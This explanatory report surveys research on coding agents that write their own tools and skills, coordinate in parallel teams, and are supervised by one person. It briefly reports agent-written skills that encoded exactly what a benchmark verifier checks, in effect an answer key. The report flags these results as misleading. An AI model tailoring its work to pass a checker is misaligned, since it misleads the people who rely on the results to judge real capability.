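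**Repairing.** When the data or software around a tool changes, Amazon's system can repeat the building and testing steps. It puts the new version into use only after the tool passes the new cases and a person reviews it. Repair can also make a tool worse. One decision in the warehouse procedure depends on the average load on a conveyor belt over five minutes. The first version of the tool calculated this almost correctly but left out readings from the exact start of the period, and it failed six tests. Two rounds later, the tool failed fewer tests but averaged over ten minutes, so it no longer followed the procedure.

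**Retiring.** MUSE-Autoskill can merge overlapping skills and remove those that keep failing or go unused. Duplicates accumulated quickly in Microsoft's results. Of the 15 most used tools that its two models saved while working in the simulated company, seven were for the same chat system. Each extra tool makes it harder for an agent to choose the right one, and a repair may fix one copy but miss the others.

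### Tools that last for one task

Xia and colleagues tested Live-SWE-agent on the 500 problems of SWE-Bench Verified. They compared it with an agent that used the same basic harness without the instructions and reminders about tools.

| Model | Shell alone | Shell and tool creation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% |

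All four models solved more problems. The average cost per problem rose from $0.56 to $0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fell by one cent for GPT-5. Xia and colleagues took the scores for the shell alone from published results where they could, so some of these small differences may come from how the two tests were run.

Xia and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 50 of the problems. The agent solved 31 without tool creation, 32 when only its opening instructions mentioned tools, and 38 when it also received a reminder about tools after every command. The reminder raised the number of tools only slightly, from 2.9 to 3.3 per problem. Xia and colleagues think it led to tools better suited to the problem. It may also have helped simply by making the agent stop and think. Telling these explanations apart would require testing a reminder that did not mention tools.

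The same instructions can make weak models perform much worse. GPT-5-Nano solved 22 of the 50 problems with the shell alone but only 7 with tool creation. It failed to identify the tools' purpose and often got stuck in a loop.

Live-SWE-agent deletes its tools after each problem, so its results support writing tools during a task but do not show that keeping them would help with later tasks.

### Tools that agents save between tasks

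In Microsoft's study, Mak and colleagues gave agents a shell and a lasting folder, ran the tasks one after another and encouraged the agents to save a library of reusable tools. The agents scored 1.6 points lower than with the shell alone on the software-company tasks and 0.2 points lower on the finance, consulting and law tasks, but both differences could be due to chance.

| Tasks and model | Tools created | Used in a later task | Successful calls to saved tools | Successful runs of new code |
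|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company, Opus 4.8 | 21 | 12 | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Software company, GPT-5.5 | 12 | 6 | 83.7% | 88.3% |
| Professional work, Opus 4.8 | 32 | 14 | 96.4% | 96.1% |
| Professional work, GPT-5.5 | 10 | 10 | 80.1% | 86.2% |

The agents called at least one self-made tool from their libraries in about two-thirds of the software-company runs and in more than half of the other runs. But these models could already write working code for most steps, so saved tools could prevent few failures. GPT-5.5 had more trouble calling its saved tools than writing new code. On the professional tasks, this was mostly because it passed arguments that the tools rejected.

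Saved tools shortened the agents' median shell call on the professional tasks from 12 lines to five. However, Mak and colleagues found that runs with self-made tools used an average of 63,000 more tokens in total than runs of the same tasks with the shell alone.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

SkillsBench mainly tests written instructions, although some of its skills include scripts. Its 87 tasks come with curated skills, which people wrote and reviewers checked. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, these skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. In one task, the agent has to identify flood risks from river measurements. The skill for this task names the statistical method that US government hydrologists use and gives the function calls for it. With the skill, the pass rate rose from 1.9 to 68.5 percent.

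The average gain is probably larger than an ordinary user would see, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Short and medium-length skills raised pass rates by about 20 points, but the longest raised them by only 0.7.

Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills. One agent received the task and a guide to writing skills, with instructions not to solve the task. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only the resulting skills.

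| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Self-written skills lowered the pass rates by 8.1 to 11.5 points. To find out why, Li and colleagues read through individual runs, chosen mostly for their extreme results. In ten of the 12 runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened or mentioned the skills. In Claude Code, both agents worked within one run, and in one task writing the skills took so long that the second agent never produced its answer. When agents did follow their skills, some confidently repeated a mistake. One skill for measuring vital signs by radar replaced several cross-checks with a single script, whose limits were too loose to flag an implausible result.

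The best result for a self-written skill was misleading because the first agent had listed in the skill the exact parts of a web page that the verifier, the automatic check that accepts or rejects an agent's work, would inspect. The skill was an answer key for that task and would have been little use for another.

These findings explain only part of the drop. Skills that the second agent never opened cannot have helped or misled it.

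A test in finance had a milder result. In *FinSkillBench*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) gave agents tasks such as building an investment portfolio or checking it against a client's rules. Curated skills with working scripts raised the average score by 16.2 points. When agents wrote their own skills first, the score rose by 0.5 points, which could be chance, and median token use doubled to about 40,000. The agents loaded their skills in nearly 98 percent of these runs, so the skills failed to help even when the agents read them.

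MUSE-Autoskill got more from self-written skills by having an agent attempt each task before writing a skill for it. Lin and colleagues gave the agent 75 SkillsBench tasks, had it turn a usable attempt at each into a skill, and then had it try the same task five more times with that skill. The average score rose from 46.95 to 53.42 percent. Codex and Claude Code, which made skills by their own methods in the same experiment, gained 2.7 and 1.8 points.

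MUSE-Autoskill produced skills for 47 of the tasks, and its score on those rose from 74.9 to 85.2 percent, above the 81.2 percent it reached with human-written skills. Lin and colleagues counted the other 28 tasks as zero, but the agent lost almost no points this way, since its overall score without skills implies that it had earned practically none on those tasks before. The skills made the agent more reliable at tasks it could already do some of the time.

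Lin and colleagues tested each skill on the task it came from, so a skill could also help by recording details of that task. The skill for a cruise-control simulation included both general advice on tuning the controller and the exact file format that the verifier required. With this skill, the agent's success rate rose from 40 to 100 percent, and that of a different agent, Hermes, rose from 20 to 60 percent. The skill therefore helped another agent, but the experiment cannot show whether it would help with another control problem.

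### Tools for warehouse alarms

The Amazon system repeats the same decisions on new data, which is where a saved tool should help most. Before Kujanpää and colleagues added the tools, the agent wrote new code for every decision, and the hardest alarms could take more than 100 model turns. With the tools, the median time to handle an alarm in production fell by 42 percent. If a tool crashes, the agent goes back to writing code for that decision.

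On 1,500 past alarms, the tools reduced the error rate from 2.8 to 1.8 percent with one model and from 1.7 to 0.8 percent with another. The second reduction is 53 percent, but that is only about nine fewer errors per thousand alarms. With the tools, the agents no longer used similar but wrong measurements or misreported right answers, as they sometimes had without them.

### Why the results differ

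| Study | When the agent wrote the tool or skill | Where it reused it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | During the task | Same task | 3.2 to 4.8 points higher |
| Mak and colleagues | During the current or an earlier task | Same and later tasks | No detectable change |
| Li and colleagues | Before anyone attempted the task | Same task | 8.1 to 11.5 points lower |
| Bek and colleagues | Before answering | Same task | No detectable change |
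| Lin and colleagues | After an attempt at the task | Repeats of that task | 1.8 to 6.5 points higher |
| Kujanpää and colleagues | Before deployment, from past cases | Same decisions, new alarms | 36 to 53 percent fewer errors |

Agents seem to write much better skills after attempting the task. Li and colleagues and Lin and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5.5 on largely the same tasks. Self-written skills lowered its score by 11.3 points when an agent wrote them without solving the task, and raised it by 2.7 points when the agent wrote them after an attempt. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as how the harness presented the skills, so the timing may not explain the whole gap. But an agent that has tried a task knows which steps went wrong and doesn't have to guess from the instructions alone.

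Validation has the most direct evidence, because Kujanpää and colleagues varied it while keeping the decisions the same. Testing and repair raised the share of fully correct tools by almost ten percentage points when the model already had a record of past work. None of the other studies had such a large set of known answers for each tool.

The warehouse agent's work was also much more repetitive. It makes the same 44 decisions again and again, so a tool that works on one alarm will probably work on the next. Microsoft's tasks shared a file store and a chat system, but the work differed from task to task. A saved tool could spare the agent some typing without helping it decide what a contract or spreadsheet required.

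Agents can also reuse a tool more easily within the task they wrote it for, because its code and purpose are still in the context window. In a later task, an agent has to find the tool and work out the right arguments, which GPT-5.5 often got wrong. Even within one task, reuse doesn't always help, since the agents in *FinSkillBench* wrote and used their skills in the same run and gained almost nothing.

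A model may be too weak or too strong to benefit much from building its own tools. GPT-5-Nano could not build useful tools, while the much stronger models in Microsoft's study may have gained little because they could rewrite most tools when they needed them. Amazon's system, like LATM, avoids this problem by having a strong model build the tools and smaller, faster models use them.

Training can partly make up for a model's small size. Tam and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 13 kinds of puzzle. They had it write tools from easy examples and tested those tools on hard ones, so a tool that fitted only the easy examples would fail. On new kinds of puzzle, the trained model answered about 80 percent correctly, compared with 74 percent for a model with 30 billion parameters that wrote tools without this training.

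### When a tool repays its cost

A tool is worth keeping if it saves more work than it causes:

*N* × *s* > *B* + *U*

Here *N* is the number of times agents will use the tool, *s* is the average saving per use, *B* is the amount spent building and testing it, and *U* is the amount spent keeping it working over the same period. The values of *s*, *B* and *U* have to be in the same unit, such as minutes, tokens or dollars.

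In this invented example, a tool takes 60 minutes to build and test, needs 30 minutes of upkeep a year and saves five minutes per use. It saves more time than it takes in the first year if agents use it more than 18 times. An agent writing a weekly report would use it 52 times and save 260 minutes, well above the 90 minutes of work. For a monthly report, the tool would save only 60 minutes a year, so the agent should write a new script each time unless the report will continue for more than two years. At two years, the time saved would only equal the 120 minutes spent.

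Failures raise the number of uses a tool needs before it saves time overall. If one use in ten fails and takes 20 minutes to sort out, the average saving falls from five minutes to 2.5, and the tool needs more than 36 uses. The time saved by successful tools also has to make up for the time spent building tools that are never used again. In Microsoft's software-company tasks, Opus 4.8 saved 21 tools but used only 12 of them in a later task.

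Lin and colleagues measured the tokens and time needed to create and use skills. MUSE-Autoskill used a median of 364,000 tokens to create a skill, which then reduced the median run from 579,000 tokens to 499,000. At that rate, a skill has saved more tokens than it took to create by its fifth use, if upkeep takes none. Codex's skills never save tokens overall, because they increased the tokens per run from 325,000 to 922,000. But they cut the median run by almost nine minutes and took less than four to create, so a user who cares mainly about speed would benefit after one use.

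Amazon used about 800,000 tokens to generate its whole tool library. In production, the tools save about 8,800 tokens of model output per alarm, so they make up for the tokens used to generate them after roughly 91 alarms. The agent has used the tools on more than 5,000 alarms. This calculation leaves out the work of the experts who specified the right answers and the people who review new versions, which might cost a smaller company more than the tokens.

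### How a saved defect repeats

A saved tool repeats its mistakes as reliably as its correct steps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent has a 2 percent chance of making a certain mistake whenever it writes a program. If it writes a new program for each of 100 tasks, it will get two wrong on average. If it writes one program and uses it 100 times, the average is still two, but there is a 98 percent chance that every result is right and a 2 percent chance that all 100 are wrong. One good test before saving the tool lowers the risk for all 100 tasks.

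Self-written skills can pass on an assumption in the same way. For a SkillsBench task about the mass of a scanned object, one agent wrote a skill stating that the file's measurements were in millimeters, and included a script that converted them. In both later runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent relied on the skill and used the script without checking the assumption against the file, and its answer differed from the expected mass by a factor of 1,000. The curated skill warned against this assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the verifier to accept the millimeter reading as well, so the assumption may have been reasonable.

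A correct tool can also become wrong when a service it relies on changes. One service that Amazon's agent uses switched its results from percentages to decimals without notice, so 75 became 0.75. A tool that compares this number with a threshold such as 50 would keep running but give the wrong answer from then on. Because the tool doesn't crash, the agent has no reason to write new code for that decision. An agent that writes a new program each time might notice the change and adapt, but it might also adapt silently on some runs and fail on others.

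Because a saved tool works the same way each time, such a change is easier to see across many runs. Amazon's system records the version, inputs and outputs of every call, and a separate agent that reviews these records in batches detected that the values had shifted. Engineers can then correct one tool instead of looking for the same mistake in hundreds of discarded scripts, and they can use the records to find which earlier alarms the faulty version handled.

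## Ways of running many agents at once

Even with good tools, a coding agent works through its task one step at a time, so a person with more work than one agent can finish may start several. Someone then has to divide the work, keep the agents from overwriting each other's files, and combine the results. The common arrangements differ mainly in who does this.

### Sessions, subagents and shared task lists

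In independent parallel sessions, a person starts several agents and gives each its own task. The agents can work without information about each other. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a screen for this called agent view. According to Anthropic's guide, sessions started there report only to the user. The user is responsible for dividing the work and making sure the results work together.

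An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and starts subagents, each with its own context window. A subagent receives a written assignment, may read dozens of files to complete it, and returns a short report. This leaves the orchestrator's window free for the overall plan, but the orchestrator receives only what the report contains. Claude Code's subagents cannot communicate with each other, as Osmani notes in *Claude Code Swarms*. If people know the steps in advance, an ordinary script can replace the orchestrator.

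A larger group can work from a shared task list. Each agent claims an open task, finishes it and claims another. A task that depends on others opens only when they are done. Claude Code's version, called "agent teams", is off by default. One session leads the team and starts the others, which can message each other. A group can also work without a leader, as the one that wrote Anthropic's C compiler did.

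| Arrangement | Who divides the work | What the agents share | Who combines the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sessions | The person | The project's files, if anything | The person |
| Orchestrator and subagents | The orchestrator | The files; reports go only to the orchestrator | The orchestrator |
| Group with a task list | A lead agent, or each agent by claiming tasks | The list, the files and sometimes messages | Each agent adds its own work, or the lead does it |

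### Three tickets, two of them in one file

Software teams had to coordinate parallel work long before they had agents, and most use a program called Git to do it. Git stores a project's history as a series of commits, which are saved sets of changes. People can work on separate branches of that history and merge them later.

Suppose an online shop has three open tickets. Ticket A asks for a product list that ignores capital letters when it sorts. Ticket B asks for an option to reverse the order. Ticket C corrects the phone number on receipts. A and B, which come from an example by Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, both change the same line of the same file:

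```
sorted(names)
```

If agents edited the same folder, one might run its tests while another's change was half finished, then try to fix an error it didn't cause. Each agent therefore gets a Git worktree, a separate working folder that shares the project's stored history. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) recommends worktrees over full copies because copying a large project takes a lot of time and disk space.

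The work then goes like this:

1. The harness creates three worktrees from the same commit.
2. Each agent edits its files, runs its tests and commits the result.
3. Ticket C merges without trouble, since nobody else touched the receipts.
4. Ticket A merges too. The line is now `sorted(names, key=str.lower)`.
5. Agent B has replaced the original line with `sorted(names, reverse=descending)`. Git finds two different replacements for one line and reports a merge conflict.
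6. Someone writes `sorted(names, key=str.lower, reverse=descending)` and runs the tests for both tickets.

In the independent arrangement, the person often discovers the conflict only at step 5. An orchestrator that has read both tickets can avoid it by giving A and B to the same subagent. On a task list, B can depend on A. A lock, which marks a task as taken, would not help. It stops two agents from both doing ticket A, but one of them can still take ticket B and edit the same line.

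*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) presents CAID, a system built on these methods. A manager agent draws a graph of the dependencies between parts of the project and assigns a part only after everything it depends on has been merged. It gives closely connected files to the same agent. If a merge fails, the agent that caused the conflict has to fetch the latest version and resolve the conflict.

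On PaperBench, where agents reproduce the code of a research paper, a managed team scored higher when its members worked in separate folders. A single agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 57.2 percent. The team scored 63.3 percent when each member had its own folder, called a worktree, and 55.5 percent when members shared one folder and the manager told them to keep to their own files.

Conflicts like the one between A and B are common. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed 747 pairs of changes that agents had proposed to the same projects at about the same time. It found conflicts in 19.8 percent of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7 percent of pairs from different products.

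Mediratta and colleagues tested whether agents can satisfy two programming requests together, using 155 pairs for which this is possible. In "contradictory" pairs, both requests change the same code, and merging two separate solutions fails. In "complementary" pairs, the two pieces of code must agree on something, such as the format in which one passes data to the other. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of the pairs, and the table shows the share for which it satisfied both requests.

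| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Orchestrator with two subagents | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| At once, told that another agent exists | 26% | 60% |
| At once, able to exchange messages | 20% | 63% |

Messages helped little, even though the agents usually wrote about the right things. Some read their messages too late. Others agreed on a sound design, but then each left the merging to the other, or they caused a conflict by changing the quotation mark style. When the researchers gave each agent the other's full request and told both to solve the two requests together, success rose to 56 and 83 percent. Much of the difficulty therefore came from agents not knowing each other's task. The researchers chose these pairs because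 they interfere, so the failure rates can't be used to estimate how often an average pair of tickets would fail.

Changes that merge without a conflict can also produce faulty code. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which one agent speeds up a shop's software by keeping recent prices in memory, and makes the existing update function clear any price that changes. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Both changes pass their tests, and Git merges them. But the new function doesn't clear the prices held in memory, so when the shop uses it to lower a price from 100 to 80, customers still see 100.

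How often this happens in practice is unclear. When the researchers constructed such clashes with real functions from Django, a widely used web framework, 97 percent of runs failed. But in 834 runs on pairs of changes that Django's maintainers had accepted, they found only one clash. Reviewers had probably made those changes compatible before accepting them. In the constructed cases, a short, accurate description of the other change rescued 82 percent of the runs.

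### Why speed lags behind the number of agents

If each ticket takes 20 minutes, one agent needs an hour for all three. Three agents need 20 minutes plus the time to resolve the conflict, say 30 minutes in all, which is half as long.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes the limit:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *n*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that can run in parallel and *n* is the number of agents. If eight hours of a ten-hour project can run in parallel, *p* is 0.8. The other two hours go to planning, merging and final tests. With four agents, the eight hours shrink to two and the project takes four hours. With 16 agents, it takes two and a half hours, a speedup of four, and adding more agents can't bring it below two hours.

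The law assumes that adding an agent costs nothing. If each additional agent also brings six minutes of merging, the result changes:

| Agents | Amdahl's law alone | With six minutes of merging per added agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 4 | 4 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 8 | 3 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 16 | 2.5 hours | 4 hours |

Sixteen agents are now slower than eight. If a person reads every change before it merges, that time belongs in the last column too.

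CAID ran into this limit. Its agents write code in parallel, but their work merges one piece at a time and has to pass tests. Geng and Neubig compared one agent with a team of a manager and four engineers on Commit0-Lite, where agents write Python libraries from an outline. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team scored 59.1 percent and the single agent 53.1 percent, but the team took 26 minutes instead of 12 and cost about four times as much. The team also took 3.7 times as many steps, so working in parallel did save time per step.

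With eight engineers, the score fell and the cost rose further. Dividing the work well mattered more than having a large team. In two runs on the same library, the team passed 34.3 percent of tests when the manager assigned someone to a central file and 8.7 percent when it never did. The single agent passed 17.4 percent.

A team of agents uses more tokens than a single agent because its members read much of the same material and also send each other messages. Each agent has to read enough of the project to understand its part.

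### Google's study of scaling agent systems

A slower and more expensive team of agents may still be worth using if it does better work. Google researchers tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 combinations of model, team design and benchmark, according to a summary of the same title for a wider audience (Kim and Liu, 2026). A revised version covers 260, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks. *PACE* (2026), a later paper on the same question, cites the study as published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

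The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked separately and software joined their answers without comparing them. The second had an orchestrator. In the third, the agents debated until they agreed, and the fourth combined an orchestrator with direct messages between agents. All had the same tools and instructions, and each team's agents together got as many steps as the single agent.

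| Benchmark | One agent | Orchestrator | Best of the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. To assess a merger, one agent can study the news and regulation, another the company's official filings, and a third the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent working through the same sources one after another ran out of steps before it had searched broadly enough.

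Teams of agents do badly on the Minecraft tasks because each step depends on the last. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. In one team, an orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The first two used up steps and added nothing. The worst team, whose members worked separately, succeeded on 17 percent of these tasks.

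Using several agents instead of one changed performance by an average of −0.3 percent across all benchmarks and team designs. The last two benchmarks used only 20 tasks for each combination, so small differences there mean little.

Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula to predict success from features of the model, the team and the task. It implies that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of the tasks. On the two programming benchmarks, this rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases. The 45 percent figure is less reliable than the general pattern, because it comes from dividing two estimates, 0.040 by 0.236, and the first could easily be zero.

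Kim and colleagues report that errors multiplied 17.2 times when agents worked separately and 4.4 times with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, and do not count wrong results. Teams of separate agents failed on 63 percent of tasks, only about 1.2 times the 53.4 percent rate for single agents. When the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, the error figure by itself had no detectable effect on success.

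An orchestrator did catch some mistakes. In 16 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark, single agents left out a fact they had already established, while orchestrated teams did so in 8 percent. Such checks matter because, as *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out, each subagent works on a different part of the task, so the whole is right only if every part is. If 16 agents each have a 95 percent chance of getting their part right, and nothing catches their mistakes, the chance that the whole is right is 44 percent.

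### Later tests of the 45 percent rule

In all the benchmarks in Google's study, the agents worked without a user. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service, using about 7,950 simulated conversations for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Their team of agents had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that operated the database and an adviser on company policy.

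The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the two comparisons where the rule predicted a benefit, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a limit on tokens, it matched the single agent at best and used 5.5 times as many tokens. But Yang and Shi acknowledge that the design was flawed. The orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its instructions to change data exactly as written. They had a corrected version ready but did not run it on the full test. Their results are therefore strong evidence against this team but weaker evidence against the rule.

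*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) argues more broadly that many of the gains reported for teams come from the extra computing they use. With equal numbers of reasoning tokens, one agent matched or beat several on questions that require combining facts. The paper predicts that teams become competitive when a single agent can no longer make good use of everything in its context window, which is more likely in a long project than a short question. *PACE* lists several other comparisons in which teams lost their advantage once the budgets were equal.

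There is at least one clear exception to the supposed limit of 45 percent. *EvoMAS* (2026) presents a method that automatically searches for a good team design. It reports a lead of 7.7 points on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs, over a single agent that kept retrying until it had used as many tokens. The team and the single agent both ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the single agent already solved about 70 percent of the problems.

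### A C compiler by 16 agents

In February 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a C compiler from scratch. A C compiler translates programs written in C into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes the project.

Each agent had its own sandbox and its own copy of the code. To claim a task, it added a lock file with a name like "parse_if_statement.txt" to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted the first file and the second agent had to choose another task. When an agent finished, it fetched the others' changes, resolved any conflicts, uploaded its work and deleted its lock file. The harness then started a new session with an empty context window. There was no orchestrator, and the agents had no way to message each other. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the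 agents could generally resolve them.

Compilers suit this approach because public test suites for them contain many small programs with known results. While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. Once 99 percent passed, each agent tried to compile a different piece of open-source software.

The 16 agents then got stuck trying to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Because the kernel either works or fails as a whole, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got them moving again with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault lay in that selection, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling more of those files with GCC. Each agent had a different selection, so they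 found different bugs.

After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler at a cost of just under $20,000. It can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor. It still relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. Toward the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini had to add automatic tests that blocked such changes.

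Carlini left the compiler's code to the agents and spent most of his effort on tests, because the agents would otherwise have solved the wrong problem. The project did not compare 16 agents with four or one, so it shows what a group that size can build, but not whether 16 was a good number. Lecture slides from UT Austin make the same point to students.

### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company used agents for the proof.

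On September 1, OpenAI began running agents on several famous open problems, using an unreleased model. It divided the agents into groups, and each agent could send messages only within its group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it. About 100 agents also worked on a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction, and solved it after roughly 50 hours.

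The researchers had not expected this. They moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof ran about 10,000 agents at once and had received ideas from other groups in this way. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

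The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, so they probably spent far more effort on their own attempts than on talking to each other. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems together would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

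When many groups of agents work on the same problem, only one has to succeed, unlike when they each build part of a compiler. If ten groups each had an independent 10 percent chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 65 percent. Agents that run the same model probably miss some of the same things, so the real gain is smaller. The method also needs a reliable way to tell a right answer from many wrong ones, which Lean provides for mathematics.

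OpenAI does not say how the 10,000 agents in the winning group split the work, or whether 1,000 would have been enough. People made some of the important choices, including the move to Navier–Stokes. Credit is disputed because OpenAI began after hearing a rumor about unpublished work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work, but says it cannot rule out that anonymized data from the two men's use of its products helped improve its models.

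### When to add a second agent

For most everyday work, the usual advice is to keep the setup simple. Anthropic recommends a single session or subagents, rather than a team, for tasks that run in sequence, edit the same files or depend heavily on each other. The UT Austin slides warn against running two tasks in parallel if both have to settle the same open design question, or if one needs something the other hasn't designed yet. A cautious user would therefore let one agent read the project and settle the shared decisions, then start others only when the remaining parts are clearly separate.

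Simple harnesses also do well. Mini-SWE-agent has one agent, one tool and about 100 lines of code. Its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, *Harness Engineering*, 2026), although the scores come from different models and dates.

Geng and Neubig argue the opposite for long projects, concluding that people should use a team from the start. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on PaperBench, running a single agent first and then the team scored 66.8 percent, compared with 63.3 percent for the team alone, but it took 65 minutes instead of 35 and cost 50 percent more. Doubling a single agent's limit from 100 steps to 200 made little difference and did not close the gap with the team.

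The two positions overlap, since the cautious advice is to use one agent for the planning and CAID does that too. Its manager works alone at first, reading the project, preparing the shared files and mapping the dependencies before any engineer starts. In Geng and Neubig's test, the single agent instead attempted the entire job before the team began, which is wasteful if the team is needed anyway. For the shop's three tickets, a minute of planning by one agent would show that A and B change the same line. One agent could then do both while another did C. At 20 minutes per ticket, they would finish in 40 minutes, ten minutes later than three agents but with no conflict to resolve.

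## How many agents one person can supervise

However a group of agents divides its work, a person still has to answer the agents' questions, redirect those that go wrong and decide whether to accept what they produce. Robotics researchers faced a similar problem in the early 2000s, when robots became able to work for a while without a driver. They call the number of robots one person can keep usefully at work "fan-out", a term that also applies to software agents.

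### Neglect time and interaction time

Fan-out depends mainly on two averages, which Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define. Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to get it working at its best again. During one robot's neglect time, the person can deal with NT ÷ IT other robots. Adding the robot itself gives:

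FO = NT ÷ IT + 1

An earlier paper, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, has an equivalent formula.

Suppose a coding agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. The fan-out is 20 ÷ 5 + 1, or five agents. The person spends five minutes on each agent in turn and returns to the first after 25 minutes, just when it needs attention again. At any moment four agents are working and one is idle while the person deals with it. *Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, would give four for the same case, because it counts only the agents at work.

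Neglect time depends on the standard the person sets. An agent may run for an hour before it stops, but if it often misreads the task in the first ten minutes and the person wants to catch that early, its neglect time is ten minutes. Someone who tolerates more wasted work can run more agents, even if the agents don't improve.

Olsen and Wood measured fan-out in races where each participant had 18 simulated robots and had to find ten targets in a maze. The robots had the same controls but differed in how they handled obstacles.

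| Robot | Average number at work, dense maze | Average number at work, sparser maze |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

People using the same controls kept as few as one or two robots working, or as many as nine, depending on the robot and the maze. A single number for how many agents a person can supervise would leave out the same kind of variation.

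Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time in advance by timing how long a robot could run before it got stuck. These estimates were too long because people redirected robots early when they saw them heading for dead ends, or didn't trust them with distant goals. A coding agent's neglect time likewise depends on both how long it can run and how long its user is willing to leave it alone.

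### Waiting time

The formula holds only if each robot gets attention as soon as it needs it. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added waiting time (WT). A robot may wait because the person is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help.

FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each agent in the example also waits five minutes, the fan-out is 20 ÷ 10 + 1, or three.

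Adding WT to IT treats every minute an agent waits as a minute of the person's time. This is reasonable when the person has overlooked a request, since that time is lost. But when the agent is waiting in a queue, the person is helping another agent, so the formula counts the same time twice. Cummings and Mitchell intend the formula to give an upper limit rather than an exact prediction.

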